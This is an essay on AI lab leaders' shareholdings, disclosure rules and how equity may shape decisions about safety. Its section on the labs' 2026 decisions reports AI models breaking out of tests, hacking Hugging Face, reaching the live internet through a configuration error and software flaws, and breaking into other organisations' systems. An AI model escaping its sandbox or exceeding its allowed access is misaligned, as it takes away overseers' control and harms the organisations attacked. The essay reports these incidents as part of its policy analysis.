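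Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, left Google in 2022 and started Inflection AI. In March 2024, Microsoft hired him to run Microsoft AI, hired most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Neither company has published what he personally received. Microsoft's lists of executive officers have not included him, so he files no reports on his shares. If he is paid partly in Microsoft stock, as its senior staff normally are, he has a very small indirect interest in OpenAI, which Microsoft partly owns.

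### Founders of private labs

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he co-founded. Press reports in early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put his share at about 84%, most of it held through other entities. Any outside investment since then would have reduced it. His is the largest known percentage among the lab heads in the table. He would bear most of the cost of holding back a profitable model, and he could release one without persuading any other large shareholder.

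Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led an investment in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, press estimates put each founder's stake at about 8%, or roughly €940 million. ASML paid €1.3 billion for about 11%, a larger stake than any one founder's.

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, at $32 billion in April 2025. The lab had said it would release no product before building a safe superintelligence, so its valuation can have depended little on revenue. Sutskever became chief executive that summer, when his co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta. His testimony in the Musk case concerned his OpenAI stake and did not establish how much of Safe Superintelligence he owns.

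Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. If that valuation included the new money, the investors got about a sixth of the company, leaving about five-sixths for Murati, her colleagues and any earlier backers. The split of those remaining shares is not public. Press reports in 2025 said Murati's board vote outweighed those of all the other directors combined, which would mean she could not lose a board vote, whatever her economic stake.

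### The Hong Kong listings

Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese labs, listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. Their leaders must now disclose more about their shareholdings than their counterparts at private American labs. Hong Kong requires directors and chief executives to report any interest in the company's shares, usually within three business days of a change, and requires the same of other shareholders once they hold 5%.

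Hong Kong also requires listed companies to disclose their directors' interests in competing businesses, a rule that would be useful elsewhere. A director of a Hong Kong-listed lab who owned part of a rival would normally have to reveal the stake, even if the two companies never dealt with each other. US related-party rules, by contrast, apply only when there is a transaction.

MiniMax gives some shares extra votes. Its stock exchange normally requires holders of these shares to own at least 10% of the company between them when the company lists, and caps each share at ten votes. Anthropic's Class F share would not fit within those limits.

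### New York's ownership list

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly covers safety plans and incident reports, but it also requires large developers to register with the state and disclose who owns them. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists the registration requirement among the differences from California's similar law, SB 53. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic must register.

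The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a private developer to list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more.

Few lab heads would appear in these disclosures. OpenAI would have to list the Foundation and Microsoft, but Altman has no direct stake and Brockman's 3.5% is too small to be listed. Anthropic had no owner with 50% of its shares in November 2026. It might have to list Founder LLC if the state decides that 50.1% of the votes counts as an "interest", which the section does not define. If Anthropic had stayed private, it would have had to list Amazon and Google but not the founders.

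Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines would each have to pass $500 million in revenue before the duty applied to them. If Mistral met the law's size tests, the list would include a founder like Mensch, who holds about 8% of the company.

It is also unclear how much the public will see. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. Officials could argue that they may publish the owners too, since the law withholds only contact details, or that the law requires only a list of company names.

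The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* distinguishes this from the fines of up to $3 million for other violations. A year's delay would cost $365,000, about what OpenAI took in every four minutes at its September 2026 rate of revenue. The law also bars large developers from operating in New York without a current filing, which may worry them more.

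The RAISE Act does not cover leaders' investments in other companies. As of early December 2026, no other US law aimed at AI developers and no published voluntary agreement among the labs covered them either. The agreements dealt with matters such as safety testing and internal controls.

### Proposals and objections

The broadest proposal would make large private companies file reports similar to those of listed companies. Senator Jack Reed introduced a bill in 2022 that would have covered companies worth $700 million or more, not counting insiders' shares, as well as very large employers. It did not become law. Such a rule would have required Sutskever and Murati to publish their stakes, and OpenAI to publish Brockman's years before the trial. It would still have revealed little about investments in other companies.

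The House Oversight Committee and the ten state attorneys general asked only about OpenAI. Requests like these can produce a lot of detail about one company and none about its rivals.

Governments already require wider disclosure from people in other jobs. Senior US officials publish their assets in broad ranges. Doctors who run drug trials must tell the drug's sponsor about large shareholdings they have in it, so that the sponsor can report them to the regulator. Lab heads could similarly list their stakes in companies that supply, buy from or compete with their labs. They would need higher ranges than the officials' form, which stops at "over $50 million" and so would not distinguish Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion from his $633 million stake in Stripe.

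Privacy is a serious objection to disclosure. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that let anyone look up companies' beneficial owners, finding that it interfered too much with private life. An investor with small stakes in hundreds of start-ups would also reveal those companies' business, and some founders might refuse money from someone who had to publish the deal. Limiting disclosure to companies connected with the lab would reduce both problems.

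Rich people also worry about their safety. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. Publishing exact stakes would probably add little to this danger for the heads of famous labs, since newspapers already estimate their fortunes. It could add more for a little-known researcher with a large holding, which is a reason to limit any disclosure rule to people who run a lab or sit on its board.

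Some critics doubt that disclosure does much good. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosing Altman's stake in Helion might similarly leave the public no better at judging what he says about fusion.

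Directors can do more with the information than those volunteers could. They can remove an executive from a negotiation or refuse a deal, as OpenAI's board did with Helion. That supports full disclosure to the board, which OpenAI's chairman has testified Altman provides. Publishing the list would let outsiders check whether the board had used it, which they can't do while both the holdings and the policy are secret.

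## Whether a stake changes a leader's decisions

Publishing what lab heads own would matter most if their holdings affect their decisions. The argument that a stake in the lab has this effect rests on three claims: a leader's wealth rises with the lab's value, people act partly to increase their wealth, and some choices that raise a lab's value, such as training models faster or releasing them with less testing, also increase the danger to the public. If all three are true, a stake pushes its holder towards taking risks with other people's safety.

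### Does another billion matter?

An equity stake ties a leader's wealth to the lab's value. A founder with 1.8% of Anthropic becomes $18 richer on paper for every $1,000 the company gains in value. A leader who refuses a stake may still benefit from the lab's growth through outside holdings, as Altman could through his stake in Helion.

It is less obvious that another billion dollars changes how a very rich person behaves. Altman says there is nothing more he wants to buy. But very rich people still ask for more shares. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and in November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could be worth about $1 trillion if the company meets its targets. Musk said he wanted influence over the company more than money, but the award consists of shares, which would give him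 both.

Some lab heads probably care more about power and status than about money, and those motives also push them to move fast. Altman's wish to leave a mark on the world does not depend on owning shares. This is a good reason not to rely on a no-equity rule. But a stake could still do harm by giving a leader who already wants to be first another reason to hurry.

### When caution pays

Defenders of founder equity can also argue that safety protects a lab's value. A lab whose models attack other companies will lose customers and face lawsuits, so a large shareholder should want to prevent that. Caution can also help with hiring. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He wrote that those companies then became much more interested in the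 practice, almost without fail. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this effect but suspected that some candidates cite the practice to seem a good fit.

A shareholder has less reason to care about harm that customers and recruits never see, or that falls on people who cannot make the company pay. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont decided to keep releasing C8, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, rather than pay to destroy it. The decision eventually cost DuPont about $1 billion. Shapira and Zingales (2017), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents from the resulting trials to work out how the choice would have looked at the time. They concluded that, given the chance of being caught, polluting was probably the best choice for the company, even though prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. They found no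 failure of corporate governance behind the decision, and managers with more shares would have had the same reason to pollute.

Some kinds of caution can even raise a lab's value at its rivals' expense. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, pointed out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such rules more easily than a lab still trying to catch up. A founder with a large stake therefore has more reason to support a delay that binds every lab than one that binds only his own. This incentive doesn't make the proposal a bad one, since a rule for every lab would also do more for safety than a delay at one.

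### The argument for a stake

The standard case for giving managers equity comes from agency theory, the study of what happens when one person acts on another's behalf. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling describe a manager who owns her whole company. If she spends $1 million on a private jet that the business does not need, she loses the whole $1 million. If she sells 95% of the company and then buys the same jet, she loses $50,000 and the other shareholders lose $950,000. The smaller her stake, the more reason she has to buy the jet.

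AI labs can waste very large sums. Anthropic has outlined plans to spend $900 billion on computing infrastructure by 2045, according to The Irish Times. If 1% of that were wasted, each of its founders would lose about $160 million through their shares. If OpenAI wasted as much, Altman would lose nothing directly.

A leader with a stake also loses money when things go wrong. If a disaster halved Anthropic's market value from its first-day close, Amodei would lose more than $11 billion on paper. Altman would probably lose his job and reputation in a similar disaster at OpenAI, but he owns no shares in the company.

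Unvested equity also discourages leaders from leaving. In 2005 hundreds of American companies let executives' options vest early, because a new accounting rule was about to make unvested options more expensive to report. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that the share of chief executives who left voluntarily then rose from 6% to 19%. This is good evidence about executives in general, though keeping a leader is only useful if the leader is good. The finding may not apply to the people who run AI labs. Altman has run OpenAI for seven years without a stake, and Sutskever left despite having one.

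Brockman had urged Altman to take equity but said he respected Altman's conviction in refusing. He gave no reasons for his advice in the remarks quoted in NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*. Investors' reasons for wanting Altman to hold equity are easier to guess, since they want a chief executive who loses money when they do.

Agency theory deals with conflicts between managers and shareholders, while the argument against stakes is about conflicts between shareholders and everyone else, so both can be correct. A stake makes a leader act more like a shareholder, which helps when she might otherwise waste the company's money and hurts when shareholders would profit from endangering the public.

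### Companies that foundations own

Some large companies have done well for decades under owners who cannot keep the profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk. It holds about 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital, and the latter is close to the 26% stake that the OpenAI Foundation received in OpenAI. Novo Nordisk's chief executives are professional managers who own very little of its stock.

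*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compares foundation-owned Danish companies with other Danish companies. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Earlier Danish research found them about as profitable as other companies. These results are evidence against the view that a company needs a leader with a large personal stake. But most of the companies were mature businesses, and their caution would be less of an advantage in an industry where companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead of one another.

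Foundation ownership does not guarantee patience either, since people can be impatient for commercial results without owning shares. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors announced they would leave after the Novo Nordisk Foundation demanded faster changes to the board. The company was losing ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and the foundation's chairman said the board had been too slow to recognise how the market was changing.

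Charitable ownership does not prevent harm. A charity owns about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch, which Stuttgart prosecutors fined €90 million in 2019 over its supply of engine-control units that carmakers had used to cheat on diesel emissions tests.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies and found that they were more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's. This is a warning for OpenAI, where the two boards consist mostly of the same people.

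### An illustration: one early release

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model early would add $50 billion to a lab's value but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, of which the lab would bear 5%, or $500 billion. The lab's expected share of the harm is $5 billion, so its expected gain is $45 billion. The other $9.5 trillion of harm would fall on people who get no compensation, an expected loss of $95 billion. Counting only these amounts, the release does more harm than good, though that could change if customers got far more value from the model than they paid for it.

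The leader's own decision depends on:

- *s*, her stake in the company
- *w*, the weight she gives to a dollar of other people's loss compared with a dollar of her own (at 1%, she would give up $1 to spare strangers $100)
- *k*, the value she places on everything else about releasing early, such as being first, minus what she dreads about it

She releases the model if 45*s* + *k* is greater than 95*w*. The table shows how little she would have to care about other people's losses for her to release it.

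| Stake | Her expected gain from shares | Releases if *w* is below (*k* = 0) | Releases if *w* is below (*k* = 0.5) | Releases if *w* is below (*k* = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | Never releases | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 0.9 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 9 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 11.6% |

If a leader has no stake and no other reason to hurry, any concern for the people a model might harm is enough to stop her from releasing it. But if being first is worth $2 billion to her, she will release some models that a leader with a 2% stake and no interest in being first would hold back. A no-equity rule therefore works best for leaders who care little about winning.

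A 20% stake makes a much larger difference than a 2% stake. A leader with a *w* of 5%, who would give up $1 to spare strangers $20, holds the model back with a stake of 0% or 2% but releases it with a stake of 20%, for all three values of *k*. On these numbers, the public should worry more about Zuckerberg's 14% of Meta or Musk's 42% of SpaceX than about an Anthropic founder's 1.8%. The founders' charitable pledge could reduce that stake's effect further, depending on how much they value the causes.

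Legal liability could reverse the effect of a stake. If the company had to bear more than half of the harm, its expected loss would be more than 50, and a larger stake would make the leader more careful. But half of 10,000 is 5,000, about four times Anthropic's market value, and a company cannot pay more than it has. A lab worth 1,270 could bear at most about 13% of the harm, leaving it with an expected gain of about 37. Liability can make shareholders careful about accidents the company could pay for, but much less so about catastrophes. Amodei wrote in his November essay that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but that liability alone was not enough. Mowshowitz agreed, writing that "the incentives do not line up."

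### What research on executives has found

Economists have studied managers' equity for decades, mostly at large listed American companies. In *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives* (1990), Jensen and Murphy measured how much the wealth of more than two thousand chief executives changed with their companies' value, counting salary, bonuses, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. On average, chief executives gained $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained, mostly from the shares they owned. Jensen and Murphy thought this was far too little to motivate anyone. Here is the same measure for the leaders of AI labs, counting only their shares.

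| Person | Stake | Gain per $1,000 of company value | Date of the stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | None directly | About zero | October 2026 |
| Each Anthropic founder | 1.8% | $18 | November 2026 |
| Brockman | 3.5% | $35 | Spring 2026 |
| Zuckerberg | 14% | $140 | Spring 2025 |
| Musk (SpaceX) | 42% | $420 | Before the 2026 listing |

The right measure of a leader's stake depends on the decision. *CEO Incentives and Firm Size* (Baker and Hall, 2004) explains that a private jet costs the same at a large company as at a small one, so a manager's percentage stake determines how much they lose by buying one. A change of strategy affects the value of the whole company, so the dollar value of the stake matters more. Releasing a model is more like a change of strategy. A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price from the first day's close would make each founder about $230 million richer,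 far more than the executives in Jensen and Murphy's study could have gained in a year.

#### Ownership and company value

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny's *Management Ownership and Market Valuation* (1988) examined 371 large American companies in 1980. The ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets rose as its directors' ownership increased from zero to 5%, fell between 5% and 25%, and rose again above 25%. The paper suggested that directors with more shares worked harder for shareholders, but that those with moderately large stakes were also harder to remove.

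Later research cast doubt on whether ownership caused these differences. Himmelberg, Hubbard and Palia (1999) followed companies over time in *Understanding the Determinants of Managerial Ownership*. After accounting for lasting differences between companies, they could no longer show that changes in managers' ownership affected performance. Some businesses are hard for outsiders to monitor, so their managers hold more shares, and the nature of the business also affects its value.

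Anthropic's founders together own about 13% of the company, which falls in the range where Morck and colleagues found lower company values. But the founders get most of their votes from the Class F share, while directors in 1980 mostly got theirs from the shares they owned. The founders' percentage is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to remove. Research on dual-class companies is more relevant to that question.

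#### Options and risk

Stock options should encourage risk-taking, because their holders gain more from a rise in the share price than they lose from a fall. This is hard to prove, since companies that want bold managers may also grant more options. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017), Shue and Townsend studied multi-year pay plans in which grants jumped on dates the companies had set in advance. A 10% increase in new options made the company's share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile. Most of this increase came from extra borrowing, which mainly puts lenders and shareholders at risk.

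*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012), by contrast, found little sign that companies took fewer risks after the accounting change of 2005, when many of them sharply cut option grants. The evidence that options cause risk-taking is therefore mixed, even in the best studies.

The result most relevant to AI safety is about product recalls. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Wowak, Mannor and Wowak studied American companies that make food, drugs and medical devices. Companies that gave their chief executives more of their pay in options had more recalls. The effect was weaker when the chief executive was a founder, perhaps because founders care about their company's name in ways that hired managers do not. This is reassuring about Anthropic's founders, and options are also only about 1% of their holdings. It is less reassuring about labs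 in general, because many of the staff who decide how much testing is enough hold mostly options.

#### Equity and misreporting

A leader with a large stake might also hide bad news. *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) compared American companies that had to correct their accounts with others that did not. Chief executives whose options were more sensitive to the share price were more likely to have misreported. There was no such link for ordinary shares, salaries or bonuses.

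*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) matched chief executives at similar companies who had different amounts of equity, and found no sign that those with more equity misreported more. If anything, irregularities were slightly less common among them. Whether equity encourages misreporting matters for labs because they write their own safety reports. Accountants audit a company's accounts and regulators can force it to correct them, but safety reports have much weaker checks, so leaders might find them easier to slant.

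#### Banks

Banks are a better comparison for AI labs than most companies are, because the public pays part of the cost when they collapse. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Fahlenbrach and Stulz examined large American banks before and during the 2008 crisis. Banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares beforehand and lost very large sums.

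This result weakens the case that a stake will make a lab head careful. The bank chief executives had a great deal to lose, but that did not save their banks. They seem to have believed that their bets were safe. Similarly, the prospect of losing billions would not make a founder more careful if he believed his models were safe.

#### Dates when executives can sell

Executives may also act differently around the dates when their equity vests and they can sell it. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) examines these dates, which boards had usually set years earlier, so executives could not have chosen them to suit the news. In quarters when more of a chief executive's equity vested, companies cut the growth of their spending on research and equipment and were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts. An AI lab might instead bring forward a product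 launch, which could be more dangerous than a cut in spending.

None of this research measures the risk of a catastrophe outside the company. Its subjects were mostly hired managers with millions at stake, at companies that mostly did not claim their own products could endanger humanity. The findings make it plausible that equity influences lab heads, particularly when they hold options or have a date on which they can sell, but they give no basis for estimating how much.

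### What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest specialist labs, are a rough comparison because their chief executives hold very different stakes. OpenAI stopped or postponed more than Anthropic did, usually after something had gone wrong.

In August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training runs of one kind stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to TheWrap, Brockman said at DealBook that the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

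A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found software flaws that let them reach the live internet. In late September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

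That month Altman also ruled out listing in 2026, telling Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety". Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, doubted that the decision was new. OpenAI had been pointing to a 2027 listing for months and had offered different explanations. In June, reports said Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Brockman called the first two quarters of the year "pretty rough", and by November OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted, according to Mint.

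In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version dropped a promise to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

But that spring Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from general release. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had lasted from February to June and had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay on slowing down, and new versions of two other models ten days before its listing.

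On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new advanced models, which Amodei said had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said no safety incident had prompted the change in training schedule. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei considered six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart.

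Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the original November date or check when pretraining begins. The blog still accepted that the company had probably moved the date, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay as a business risk in its October prospectus, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, which would have added more than $1 billion to Amodei's holding. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with his essay, but investors at least did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

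### Why so few cases cannot isolate equity

On a simple version of the argument against stakes, OpenAI, whose chief executive has no direct equity, should give up more for safety than Anthropic. OpenAI did shelve a model and postpone its listing, while Anthropic listed and kept releasing products. But Anthropic held back Mythos for months and delayed its next model without an incident forcing it to, while OpenAI acted after its own systems had escaped. These decisions could be read as evidence for or against the argument, and each has both a plausible financial explanation and a plausible safety explanation.

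| Decision | If money was the main reason | If safety was the main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Another breach would bring lawsuits and scare off customers | Its agents had already escaped |
| OpenAI's shelved release | An unreliable model could damage the business | Its researchers had raised concerns |
| OpenAI's delayed listing | Altman wanted a higher valuation | Managing a listing would distract from urgent safety work |
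| Anthropic's revised policy | A pause would let rivals take its customers | A pause would let less careful rivals take the lead |
| Anthropic's listing | The founders could sell some shares | The money would make it easier to resist commercial pressure |
| Anthropic's delayed training | Investors might reward a reputation for caution | Its safeguards needed more work |

Other commentators saw commercial motives in the calls for a slowdown. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought that pacing the frontier might be sincere but would also help the leading labs strategically. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Both readings apply to OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so neither depends on whether the chief executive owns shares.

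The comparison also wrongly treats OpenAI as a company whose leaders have no equity. Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion, and most employees own some of the company. Brockman also testified that he owned shares in the chipmaker Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the chipmaker, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

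Altman and Brockman both work at OpenAI, so comparing them removes the differences between companies. On 30 November they jointly signed a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Brockman and his wife had also given money to Leading the Future, a political group backing pro-AI candidates, but they cancelled a second donation of $25 million after people came to see it as opposed to safety. The donations fit the idea that a large shareholder wants looser rules, but Brockman held strong views about AI before his shares were worth much.

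The labs differed in many other ways during 2026. California's attorney general was suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had a legal reason to look careful. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing and could afford a delay more easily. The two companies' models had different faults, and different people left each company. No statistical method could identify which difference mattered, because there were only a handful of decisions and at least as many differences between the labs. The qualities that led Altman to refuse equity might also have led him to decide differently from Amodei, whether or not he held any.

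Comparing more labs does not show a clearer pattern. KTVU reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed during 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The heads of their AI work range from Altman, who has no direct stake, to Zuckerberg, who owns about 14% of Meta. Anthropic announced its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its cases only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Most of the cases were failures in testing, and a chief executive's shares may have little effect on how carefully an engineer sets up a test.

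A change in one leader's stake at a single lab would be better evidence. OpenAI's board might give Altman shares, but probably around the time of a listing, when he would also start answering to public investors every quarter. Anthropic's lock-up offers a somewhat cleaner test, because the company set its terms before anyone knew what the models of 2027 could do. Part of the founders' holdings should become eligible for sale around mid-May. If Anthropic released unusually many products in the weeks before that date, or postponed bad news until after it, that would be some evidence that the founders' shares had influenced the timing.

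## Whether equity or its absence earns public trust

Outsiders cannot measure how much a lab head's shares affect her decisions, so they judge her partly by what she seems to want. Some find a leader with nothing to gain more believable, just as a patient may be reassured to learn that her surgeon earns the same whether or not he operates. Others are more suspicious of a leader whose motive they cannot see. A fishmonger has an obvious reason to sell good fish, because he wants his customers to come back, but people wonder what is wrong with fish that a stranger gives away.

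The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that we trust people when we think they have their own reasons to take our interests seriously, usually because they want to keep dealing with us. On that account, a lab head's equity gives shareholders a reason to trust that person, and gives paying customers a weaker one. It gives much less reason for trust to someone who never buys anything from the lab but could be hurt by one of its models.

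### Altman's "trust-destroying thing"

At first Altman's lack of equity seemed to help him. When he told the Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he owned none of OpenAI, Senator Kennedy joked that he needed a lawyer or an agent. Over the next three years, the public learned of his interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, his legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and his $2 billion in holdings in companies that did business with OpenAI. Each time, anyone who remembered his Senate answer could feel misled. By September 2026, when he recorded the Vanity Fair interview, he had concluded that refusing equity had destroyed trust.

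Altman gave a different explanation on Raj Shamani's podcast. Shamani said that people had made a villain of Altman and pointed out that he had no equity. According to NDTV, Altman replied that Americans were very sceptical of people in power, and of the technology industry in particular. He said this was "probably a good thing in some ways" but had gone a little far. Such scepticism would apply to the head of any large lab, with or without equity.

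The best argument that Altman is right about equity starts from how ordinary it is for a founder to own part of his company. A founder who refuses a stake invites people to look for another motive, and Altman's outside investments gave them many possible motives to point to. His refusal also set a standard that he could easily fail. A small indirect interest in OpenAI through an old fund would not have been news if he had owned 5% of the company.

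Altman may be right that his arrangement confused people, but it is harder to believe that a normal founder's stake would have made them trust him. The most damaging complaints about him were about candour. The directors who dismissed him in 2023 said he had not been consistently open with them, and giving him shares in OpenAI would not have shown them what else he owned. Visible stakes have not protected other leaders either. Musk's lawyers used Brockman's $30 billion stake to portray him as greedy, and Anthropic's founders faced protests on the day their company listed.

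### Being trusted and deserving it

People trust someone when they rely on her, and she is trustworthy if she would do what they rely on her to do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that societies should not simply try to increase trust, because some people don't deserve it. She says we should aim to trust the trustworthy and distrust everyone else, which requires evidence of whether a person is honest, competent and reliable.

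Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, shows that a founder can seem indifferent to money without being trustworthy. He promised to give his fortune away and was known for driving a Toyota Corolla, and this apparent indifference to money was part of why customers, investors and charities trusted him. FTX's customers lost about $8 billion. At his trial in 2023, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he had thought the Corolla was better for his image than a luxury car.

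People can also distrust a founder who is telling the truth. Suppose a founder with a large stake truthfully says that her lab needs two more months to test a model. People who assume she is trying to make the model sound powerful won't believe her. Selling all her shares might make them believe her without making her statement any truer.

Giving up equity could gain a leader public trust, and holding it could lose that trust, regardless of how careful the leader is about safety. Altman explained his decision mainly by how it looked to other people, so even if he is right about that, he has said little about whether the public should trust a chief executive with shares more than one without them.

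### How people judge advisers with a known conflict

Psychologists have tested whether people adjust sensibly when they learn that an adviser has something to gain. In the best-known experiment, by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 147 students either guessed the value of a jar of coins or advised the guessers. The guessers and one group of advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. The other advisers earned more when the guess was high, and only some of them had to disclose how they were paid.

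| Adviser's pay | Disclosed? | Average advice | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher for accurate guesses | Yes | About $16 | About $14 |
| Higher for high guesses | No | About $20 | About $17 |
| Higher for high guesses | Yes | About $24 | About $18 |

The guessers took about $6 off the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with $3 when they did not. But advisers who disclosed the conflict also raised their advice by about $4, so the guesses still went up. The researchers thought disclosure might make advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning. They also thought some advisers exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice.

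The same three researchers tested these explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that disclosure could make advice more biased and that people did not discount it enough. Showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was one remedy that worked. For an AI lab, that would mean publishing an independent evaluator's assessment of a model beside the company's own.

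People may also follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments in which advisers had a reason to recommend the worse of two options. Disclosing this conflict of interest reduced people's trust in the advice, but it could make them more likely to follow it, because they felt awkward about denying the adviser a benefit they both knew about. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. Most members of the public will never deal with a lab head in person, so this finding matters more for employees and directors.

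Other studies have found different effects. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports its result in its title. Disclosure had a large effect on doctors in a study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), who sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials and varied both the quality of the trial and its funder. Among the 269 who responded, the odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. Disclosure made them more sceptical of well-designed company trials as well as poorly designed ones.

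Doctors know that drug companies have slanted research before and have been taught to look for it, while the students met their advisers once, in a game. Neither group resembles citizens forming an opinion of a famous chief executive over several years, so the experiments cannot show how much the public would discount Amodei's statements if it knew about his $23 billion. They do suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest is an unreliable way to make people's trust more accurate, because people may discount too little or too much.

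Disclosure may do more good by changing the behavior of the person who has to disclose. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and so gave better advice. A rule that made lab heads publish their stakes in suppliers might similarly persuade some to sell, or not to invest. Altman's portfolio would be a good test, since he kept investing for years while few outsiders knew what he owned.

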